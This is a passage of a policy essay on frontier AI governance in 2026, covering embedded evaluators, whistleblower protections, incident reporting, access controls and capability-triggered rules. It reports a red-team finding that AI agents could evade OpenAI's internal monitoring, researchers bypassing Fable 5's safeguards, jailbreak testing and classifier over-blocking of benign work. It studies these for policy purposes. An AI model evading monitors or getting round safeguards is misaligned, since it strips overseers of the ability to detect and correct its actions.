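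### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once a year mostly sees documents. Some evaluators now spend longer inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared the evaluators to bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. They work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

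Outside auditors have already found a problem that incident reports couldn't have revealed. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) when the testing began, so incidents in those runs could have gone unnoticed and unreported, whatever the reporting deadline. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

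Redactions limit what outsiders can learn from this access, as they did in METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research. The arrangements are also voluntary, so the companies could presumably end them when a finding would be most damaging.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report problems that auditors don't see. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing a "covered employee" who warns the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Once an employee shows that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

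The whistleblower protection covers only the few employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who discovers a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection also depends on the same mass-casualty definition of catastrophic risk. A safety employee who warned the state about the Hugging Face break-in would have had to show a reasonable belief that it pointed to a danger on that scale, or that it broke the law.

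The law protects warnings to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators. This became a practical question in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, staff who aren't sure what they may tell an embedded evaluator will probably share less.

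The Illinois General Assembly copied most of California's protections, but New York's amended law has none. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the FRONTIER Act, criticizes the bill for letting the public report incidents without protecting employees who do so. It adds that the sponsors intend the bill to override all three state laws, which would also remove the California and Illinois protections if the override extended to them.

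### Underreporting, trivial reports and cost

A company that cares only about money will hide an incident if

$$K > qF,$$

where $K$ is what a report would cost it in lawsuits, lost customers and management time, $q$ is the chance that somebody discovers the concealment, and $F$ is the fine. With a fine of 1 million dollars and a 20% chance of discovery, the company hides any incident that would cost more than 200,000 dollars to report. For a large developer, that probably includes most serious ones. Daily fines change this a lot. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, hiding an incident for 60 days past the deadline could bring a fine of up to 120 million dollars, which raises the figure to 24 million.

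Auditors and whistleblowers raise $q$. Another approach is to lower $K$. The AI Incident Reporting Act would stop anyone from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, though victims could still sue over the incident using information from elsewhere. This goes further than the similar protection for pilots, because governments also couldn't use the information to regulate the company, except to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, or to enforce the reporting duty.

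Broad definitions, by contrast, can produce too many reports. The same bill covers behavior "expressing that the model is attempting to evade human oversight" or get around safeguards. If a company ran a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 included a clumsy attempt of this kind, it would owe the Commerce Department ten detailed reports a day, or 3,650 a year. NASA handles many more aviation reports than that, but it has analysts who know what to look for. A sensible rule would have companies report serious events individually and send counts of the minor ones every few months. Commerce could write this into its regulations, since the bill tells it to minimize unnecessary burdens.

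Auditor capture is harder to prevent. Illinois lets each developer choose and pay its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, and Congress later barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The Illinois law bans a "financial interest" but doesn't specify whether a separate consulting contract counts as one. The FRONTIER Act partly offsets the incentive to be lenient, because an assessor could lose its license if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

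Even honest auditors will come from a small pool of experts. Singer and colleagues list three people who worked on *Trust but Verify* and have since moved to new jobs, one at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives incident reports. These moves don't show that any of them was biased, but a rule against auditors with industry ties would exclude much of the available expertise.

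Compliance cost is the weakest of the usual objections, at least for the current laws. They apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which very few companies can afford, and a report can be short. Repetition adds more to the cost, since a developer may have to report one event to three states and the EU under different deadlines. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says the bill's sponsors want a uniform national standard to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Congress could get most of that benefit without overriding the states, because all three state laws already provide for accepting a federal report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict.

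### The four questions applied to reporting and audits

If the skeptics are right that superintelligence isn't achievable, incident reports are useful when they help prevent ordinary accidents. Near-miss reporting can do this, as it does in aviation, and so can a duty to warn victims. The current state laws do little to prevent ordinary accidents because their definitions leave out most of them. Audits for catastrophic risk would mostly be an expense in this case, though one that companies of this size could afford.

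If superintelligence is achievable, reports and audits prevent little unless they reach an official who can act on them in time. A yearly audit could be several models out of date by the time the developer publishes it, so evaluators already inside the company are more likely to notice a sudden change. They would also be better placed to see AI systems taking over the research, which none of the state laws requires a developer to report as an incident.

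An overly broad definition of a reportable incident wastes engineers' and officials' time on trivial reports, but a regulator can correct this within months by raising the threshold. If the definition is too narrow, the government receives no reports and may wrongly conclude that nothing serious happened. California's first yearly summary could easily omit the best-known AI security failures of 2026 without breaking any rule.

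Reporting requirements are most useful for gathering evidence. They ban nothing, so a government can still add stricter measures or drop the requirements later. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for future policy, and they think California still has to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York can require some additional reporting without another law, because Senate Bill 8828 lets its AI office add reporting requirements by regulation. The federal AI Incident Reporting Act would collect much more evidence than the states do, but it limits how a report can be used against the company that filed it, which could prevent officials from acting on some of what they learn.

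## Controls on access to models, chips and dangerous materials

Access controls are meant to keep dangerous tools away from people who would misuse them. An AI company can withhold a model, a government can refuse to license a chip export, and a DNA supplier can turn down an order. A government can learn from incident reports and audits that a model is dangerous, but they don't stop anyone from using it.

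How much restricting access achieves depends on how soon the excluded people can get the same capability elsewhere and on what defenders do in the meantime. The best evidence on both comes from Anthropic's handling of its Claude Mythos models in 2026.

### Five places to limit access

| Access point | Who is screened | Who does the screening | What can get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Foreign buyers | Governments and chip sellers | Smuggled chips, and models that others train and publish |
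| Stored model weights | Staff, contractors and intruders | The developer | Insiders and skilled hackers |
| General release | Every user's requests | The developer's filters | Jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safeguards) |
| Tiers of verified users | Security teams and researchers who apply | The developer, sometimes with government approval | Borrowed or stolen accounts |
| Synthetic DNA | Customers and the sequences they order | DNA suppliers | Disguised orders, and suppliers that don't screen |

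The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to uranium, a physical material that governments could control in the nuclear era. They want governments to monitor shipments, track who holds the chips, and use features such as geolocation to find smuggled ones. Chip controls affect who can train a powerful model or run it on a large scale, but they do little to stop someone who needs only a few hours' use of an existing model.

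Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't disable the copy. Even people who think superintelligence is impossible can support protecting the weights, because the weights are also an expensive trade secret.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that one US official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls are less effective than they seem, because a company can make up for some missing chips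 by querying an American model.

### Anthropic withholds a model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

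Anthropic decided not to release the model generally. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. This program, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

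A few unauthorized users gained access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They reportedly didn't use it for hacking, but the case shows that restricted access is hard to enforce even when only a few users are approved.

On June 2 Anthropic expanded the list by about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) predicted that many other developers would have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also said that neither Anthropic nor, to the company's knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

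### The general release and the export order

One week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and said its safeguards were now robust enough. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to vetted users. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check each request. Requests that concern hacking or look like attempts at distillation go to a weaker model, as do most questions about biology and chemistry.

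Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5% of sessions. Testers in its external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior) in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short trial. The results are encouraging, but Anthropic both set the standard for release and judged whether it had met it. Outsiders can't easily tell what changed between June 2 and June 9.

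On June 12 the US government applied export controls to both models, barring foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everybody.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputes that this was dangerous. When it repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

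The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding work more often. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests are right, users around the world lost the model for over two weeks because of something they could have done with older models.

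In October Anthropic replaced Glasswing and an older program for security professionals with three tiers of access. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), individual researchers can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malware. Only organizations can apply for the second, which covers penetration testing (simulated attacks on a client's systems). Glasswing's members moved to the third. Higher tiers have fewer blocked requests but stricter identity and security checks. Everyone must let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse.

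Anthropic gives users it hasn't verified models whose safeguards "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). A security consultant whom the company turns down has to use a weaker model or a competitor's.

### Nonproliferation or resilience

Hendrycks and colleagues call for nonproliferation, which in AI means keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. They expect powerful states to restrain each other mainly by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. For rogue actors, they propose controlling chips, protecting model weights, and having AI companies detect and block malicious use. They think all nations share an interest in these measures, since even a state that wants powerful AI for itself doesn't want terrorists to have it.

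Narayanan and Kapoor, the skeptics who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", reply in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, they argue, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then ordinary paid access, then research. If the controls failed anyway, perhaps because someone found a cheaper way to train models, a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

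They would put most of the effort into resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm from any source. Their main precedent is software security. Tools called fuzzers, which anyone can download, feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and defenders benefited more than attackers because they knew their own systems better and could test them before release.

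This precedent is helpful but limited. A fuzzer finds places where a program crashes, and a skilled person usually has to turn the crash into an attack. Mythos Preview both found flaws and turned them into attacks, in many cases without human help. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that earlier transitions were rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites. They also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt a new technology, which removes their usual reason for expecting slow effects.

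They accept that restricting access might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare. They also call chip export controls a modest intervention that reasonable people can disagree about. Hendrycks and colleagues don't claim that any single barrier is enough. The two sides disagree mostly about how much time the barriers give defenders and whether governments will invest in defenses during that time.

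Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have a poor record on defenses. Resilience needs money and cooperation from many agencies, companies and local governments, whereas a president can restrict a model with one order. But resilience is useful in more futures than restrictions are, as RAND researcher Jackson argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). If AI accidents stay small, he says, resilience protects the profits from using AI, and if they spread through infrastructure and supply chains, it may decide which organizations and even countries survive.

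### How much time a restriction buys

Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a gap roughly twice as long for hacking, the field where restriction has mattered most. Both figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the lag is a matter of months.

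The lag is only a matter of months, but it leaves a meaningful gap in capability. With task lengths doubling every three to four months, a model three months behind can handle software tasks 50% to 60% as long as the leader can. A model six or seven months behind can handle tasks only 20% to 35% as long. If AI research speeds up, as the transformative view predicts, the same lag in months will mean a larger gap in capability.

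An excluded person can choose among several routes to a capability, so the delay is the shortest one:

$$D = \min(D_{\text{train}}, D_{\text{steal}}, D_{\text{bypass}}, D_{\text{open}}).$$

Access controls delay a group only as long as its fastest way around them, which may be training a similar model, stealing the weights, getting past the safeguards, or waiting for an open-weight equivalent. If chip controls leave a group with a tenth of the computing power it needs, and better methods cut that need to a third every year, training its own model would take about 25 months longer. But if someone publishes an equivalent open-weight model after six months, the group waits six months at most, and making its chips scarcer adds no further delay.

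Chip controls can still help indirectly, because the companies that publish open-weight models need chips too. If the controls slow those companies down, everyone who relies on their models waits longer. A three-month gap after four years of controls suggests this effect is small, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the restrictions.

Adding Epoch AI's six to seven months to the April announcement of Mythos Preview gives only a rough guide to when attackers might have had an open-weight equivalent, between early October and early November 2026. Others may need longer to match its ability to exploit flaws, which another Epoch AI analysis, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), judged to be about seven months ahead of trend. The same analysis found the practical gain in finding flaws unclear, and *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier 2026)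 flatly denies that Mythos is better at this than other models. If Schneier is right, attackers who only wanted to find flaws did not have to wait for an open-weight equivalent.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic updated its public ledger of AI-found flaws on November 2, near the end of that window. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck reviewed it and found 217 flaws marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to the maintainers of the affected software without being marked as fixed, as reported by Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The fixed share is therefore

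$$\frac{217}{217 + 4866} \approx 4.3\%.$$

The 4% figure is probably too low. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported on its dashboard, or about 12%. That count includes every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, describes the 217 as those of the 629 that the ledger marks as "fixed".

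The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticizes Anthropic for recording only 15 more fixes in two months. But the dashboard figure rose by 208, from 421 to 629, between Garrity's September and November reviews.

Both counts cover only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, not those that partners fixed in their own products, so even 12% is not a success rate for Project Glasswing. Anthropic says that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Nobody outside these companies can count such repairs, which may have been the program's main benefit.

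Many of the reports were also recent, and some were wrong. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false positives. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. Such reports leave no one in danger, but they lower the share of reports counted as fixed because they never lead to a security patch.

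A simple count gives trivial and disastrous flaws equal weight. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. If maintainers dealt with the worst flaws first, they removed more than 12% of the danger. But a published patch protects only those who install it, and a hospital with old equipment may not do so for years.

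The figures show that repair is much slower than discovery. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, according to the dashboard text quoted by Openwall (2026). Even if all 629 of the patches counted in November had gone to that first batch, about 60% of it would still have been unpatched after more than five months. Some of those reports later turned out to be duplicates or mistakes, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

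Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month between May and November. At that rate, clearing the remaining 4,458 reports would take almost four years, even if no new ones arrived. Restricting a model for three more months would allow about 300 more patches, while doubling the rate of repair over those six months would have allowed about 600 more. The benefit of a delay is roughly its length multiplied by the rate of repair, so nonproliferation and resilience make each other more valuable.

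AI hasn't removed this bottleneck. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000 (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Models can also write patches, but Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found that two leading models rarely fixed a serious flaw completely without changing how the software behaved (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The study covered only six flaws, all chosen for their complexity, so the models might do better on routine ones.

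VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and treats this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that the patches came in time, or that attackers didn't yet have the tools to use these flaws. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral. But in October Anthropic (2026) itself wrote that, although Glasswing's partners had found many flaws, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

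### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists can order custom DNA by mail. Since 2009, many of the larger suppliers have voluntarily screened orders as part of an industry group. They compare each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate use for anything that matches.

Mail-order DNA is dangerous with or without AI. In 2018 a Canadian team published an account of how it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA bought by mail. Screening DNA orders can stop a dangerous purchase whether the customer learned what to buy from a chatbot, a textbook or a university course. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues also approve of screening, and use it as a model for how AI companies should detect and refuse dangerous requests.

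Screening is harder for AI companies than for DNA suppliers. A DNA supplier can compare a physical product that the attacker needs with known pathogens. An AI company has to guess from a conversation whether someone means harm, and the same question can come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

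That margin of safety burdens legitimate users. Suppose a million sessions include ten by attackers, and the classifiers catch all ten. If they intervene in 5% of sessions, the highest rate consistent with Anthropic's figure, they also interrupt 49,990 sessions by other people, or about 5,000 for each attacker session. Those people still get an answer from a weaker model, which is better than a refusal. But a biologist studying a harmless plant enzyme may lose the better model for most of a day's work, even though a DNA supplier would have no reason to delay the same biologist's order.

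DNA screening has large gaps. Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. If only some suppliers screen carefully, an attacker can order from one that doesn't. A law requiring all suppliers to screen would put little burden on honest customers and would remove the advantage that careless suppliers now have over careful ones.

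AI could make screening harder. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. A software update then caught most of the redesigned toxins, but not all. Screening would be less reliable if the transformative view is right, because AI systems may then design biological agents that don't resemble anything in a database. It would still stop people who order known pathogens, and suppliers can keep improving it without restricting anyone's use of AI.

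### The four questions applied to access controls

If superintelligence isn't achievable, DNA screening and better protection for model weights are still worthwhile, because bioterrorism and theft are dangerous regardless. Restricting hacking tools can also prevent ordinary cybercrime. The case for limiting the general release of models is weaker, since millions of people lose some of the benefits of AI and determined attackers can soon get a similar model elsewhere. Chip controls cost manufacturers sales and would then have to be justified mainly by military or economic rivalry.

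If superintelligence is achievable, a few months' delay could be valuable, particularly if defenders can use AI to repair systems faster than they did in 2026. But release limits apply only once a model is ready for customers, so they don't cover a system that its developer is already using to automate AI research, or one that escapes from a test. Strong protection for weights at least keeps thieves from running a copy of such a system, and chip controls limit how many groups can build one.

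A mistaken restriction can be harmful, as when the export order on Fable 5 cut off users in every country. But the government could reverse that order within weeks, while nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is published. This is a reason to be more careful about publishing weights than about offering a model through a company's servers. It doesn't justify banning every open-weight model, since most add little to what attackers can already do. Tests of a model's abilities can help identify the dangerous ones.

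Staged access keeps more options open than either a ban or an immediate release, because a developer can admit more users as its safeguards improve. It also produces evidence. Glasswing's early users found flaws, and outside researchers exposed weaknesses in Fable 5's filters. But most of that evidence belongs to Anthropic and its partners. To judge whether the delay was worthwhile, a government would need the partners' own repair figures, which the public ledger doesn't include.

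## Rules triggered by measured capabilities

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview because of its capabilities came close to a capability-triggered rule. Under a true triggered rule, a developer or government writes down in advance which test result triggers which duty.

In the illustrative loss table, a rule triggered by measured capabilities was the best choice for anyone who put the chance of superintelligence between 5% and 60%, provided its tests worked. There has been a real case to compare this with since September 2026, when OpenAI gave a model its highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical". In December the UK government published test results that supported the rating.

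### The parts of a triggered rule

OpenAI calls its triggered rules the Preparedness Framework. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the hacking threshold, and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the duties and who decides.

| Part of the rule | What it settles | OpenAI's rule on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of concern | Which danger the rule addresses | Attacking well-protected computer systems without human help |
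| Test | How anyone finds out | Automated benchmarks and assessments by experts |
| Threshold | How much ability is too much | Working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or a complete new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal |
| Duty | What the developer must then do | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development as well as before release |
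| Decision maker | Who applies the rule | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| End | When the restrictions ease | When the leadership judges the safeguards sufficient |

A rule can fail at any of these points. A precise threshold is useless without a test for it, and a good test achieves little if the rule is vague about what it requires.

Few rules specify in detail when a duty ends. A duty could reasonably lapse when a retest shows that the original result was a false alarm, or when an open-weight model has the same ability and restricting the original model no longer protects anyone. The second condition could be met soon. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warned that this might not hold for the newest jumps in ability.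 If the same lag does apply, an open-weight equivalent of the model OpenAI released in September would appear between January and April 2027.

### Why people with opposite forecasts can accept it

People can support the same triggered rule without agreeing on whether superintelligence is achievable. A skeptic accepts the cost of the tests and expects the more expensive duties never to take effect. For someone who thinks superintelligence is achievable, the rule settles those duties before they are needed, which matters if the dangerous period could be shorter than the time it takes to pass a law.

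The Institute for Progress (IFP) applies this reasoning to automated AI research. People disagree about whether to slow such research partly because they make different predictions about how much of it AI can automate and how much that would speed up progress. IFP suggests that concrete thresholds could help them compromise, because they can agree on what should happen at a given threshold even if they disagree about whether AI will reach it. Thresholds also ease what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench bad policies and acting late may leave society exposed.

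This agreement looks a little like Mongin's bridge, which two groups support because they expect opposite results. But a skeptic who learns that a model can break into hospitals has a reason to want safeguards, whatever they predicted beforehand. The agreement is fragile if the threshold measures something the skeptic doesn't consider dangerous, because the skeptic then sees no benefit in the duties it triggers.

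### From if-then commitments to the EU code

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes the idea. In its main example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get that help from it. Companies could commit to this before any model had the ability, and would have to take the precaution only if one did.

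By then several developers had begun writing such commitments. METR had promoted the approach in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in 2024. The companies use different names for their thresholds, but all tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous abilities.

Under the EU's code of practice, developers write their own risk thresholds, but the EU's AI Office can challenge them. The EU presumes under the AI Act that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. A developer of such a model that has signed the code's safety chapter must define tiers of risk, based on measurable abilities where possible, and specify the safeguards for each tier. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier. Since August 2026, the European Commission has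 been able to fine developers that break the Act.

Companies have also weakened their voluntary commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Mengesha notes a similar provision at Anthropic and considers it a weakening of the company's commitments. In February 2026 TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

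These changes have some logic to them. If a competitor has already released a dangerous ability, a company that holds back prevents less harm and still loses customers. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all. A law that applied to every developer in its territory would remove much of this problem, but not the part caused by foreign competitors.

### How OpenAI's trigger fired

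OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for hacking, the level below Critical, in February 2026. Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused work on it that didn't meet new security controls |
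| August 18 | Announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical |
| September 3 | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence for the rating came from several tests. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on the new test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert assessments, Astra took over a computer through a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

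OpenAI could have argued that the model fell short of the threshold, because the first condition concerns "many" hardened systems and a browser and an operating system are only two. It applied the stricter reading instead. It had also started acting on August 7, when it knew only that it couldn't rule the ability out. Waiting for a firm conclusion would have delayed action by 25 days.

OpenAI had defined the threshold more fully than the duty it triggered. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, whatever the plans for release. But the April 2025 version hadn't specified those safeguards and required the company to halt further development until it had, so OpenAI designed much of its response after the alarm.

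OpenAI paused the Astra activities that fell short of the new controls and continued smaller-scale work that met them. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, in response to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved a different model. OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it announced the Critical rating. The restart is consistent with the rule if adequate safeguards were in place by then, but outsiders had to rely on the company's word that they were.

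The public version of Astra has restrictions. OpenAI initially offered advanced hacking work only to a small group of testers, and planned a wider program for defenders. In a test of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's own refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and separate filters and account checks may catch what the model lets through, so the true risk could be much lower. Much still depends on how OpenAI interprets "sufficiently minimize".

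The release came 27 days after the first announcement. A skeptic of superintelligence can take this short delay as evidence that triggered rules impose a manageable burden, while a believer may find it alarming that the highest rating didn't delay the release for longer.

### The British test

On December 1 the UK's AISI published its own results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model attacks while testers watch. In April Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. That network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route.

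GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so on all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 of computing, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them.

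The range is relevant mainly to the threshold's second condition, a complete attack on a hardened target. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended, so a well-staffed company would be harder to break into. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, also found limits. In the firm's tests against real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the elite challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the Critical rating looks right, because a model needs to meet only one of the two conditions and there is good evidence for each.

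The institute switched off the models' safeguards to measure ability. Its results therefore support the rating but can't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough to justify release, which is the more important decision.

The results also came late for the first model, 89 days after its release. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its launch, but OpenAI's framework did not make the launch depend on the outcome.

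Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said it had expected the range to hold for much longer. A test on which every new model scores 100% can't detect further increases in ability, so a rule that relies on it will soon need a harder test. At the current rate of progress, the length of software task that models can handle grows two- to threefold in five months, the time it took to build Zero Energy.

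### What the duty costs a skeptic

OpenAI's trigger fired without superintelligence. A skeptic can no longer assume that a rule's expensive duties will remain unused, and has to calculate the cost again. If AI stays a normal technology, the net cost of a triggered rule is

$$T + f\,(D - B),$$

where $T$ is the cost of testing, $f$ is the chance that the trigger fires anyway, $D$ is the cost of the duty and $B$ is the ordinary harm that the duty prevents. In the earlier example $f$ was close to zero. For hacking it is now 1.

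Some of $D$ is known. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, or about 200 million dollars for every billion. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards may also burden users by stopping legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

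If the duty imposes a burden of 5 points on the loss table's scale and prevents no ordinary harm, the triggered rule's loss in a normal future rises from 10 to 15. The rule then beats reporting alone only if the probability of superintelligence is above 16.7%, up from 5.4%. But the duty could also prevent ordinary harm, because criminals can use a hacking tool whether or not superintelligence is coming. If it prevents 4 points of that harm, the loss is only 11 and the threshold falls to 7.9%.

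Skeptics should therefore judge each trigger by the capability it measures. A duty that begins when a model can hack hardened systems or help make a biological weapon will probably take effect whether or not superintelligence is achievable, and it has some value in either case. A trigger for runaway AI research is closer to the original bargain, because skeptics expect it to fire rarely or never.

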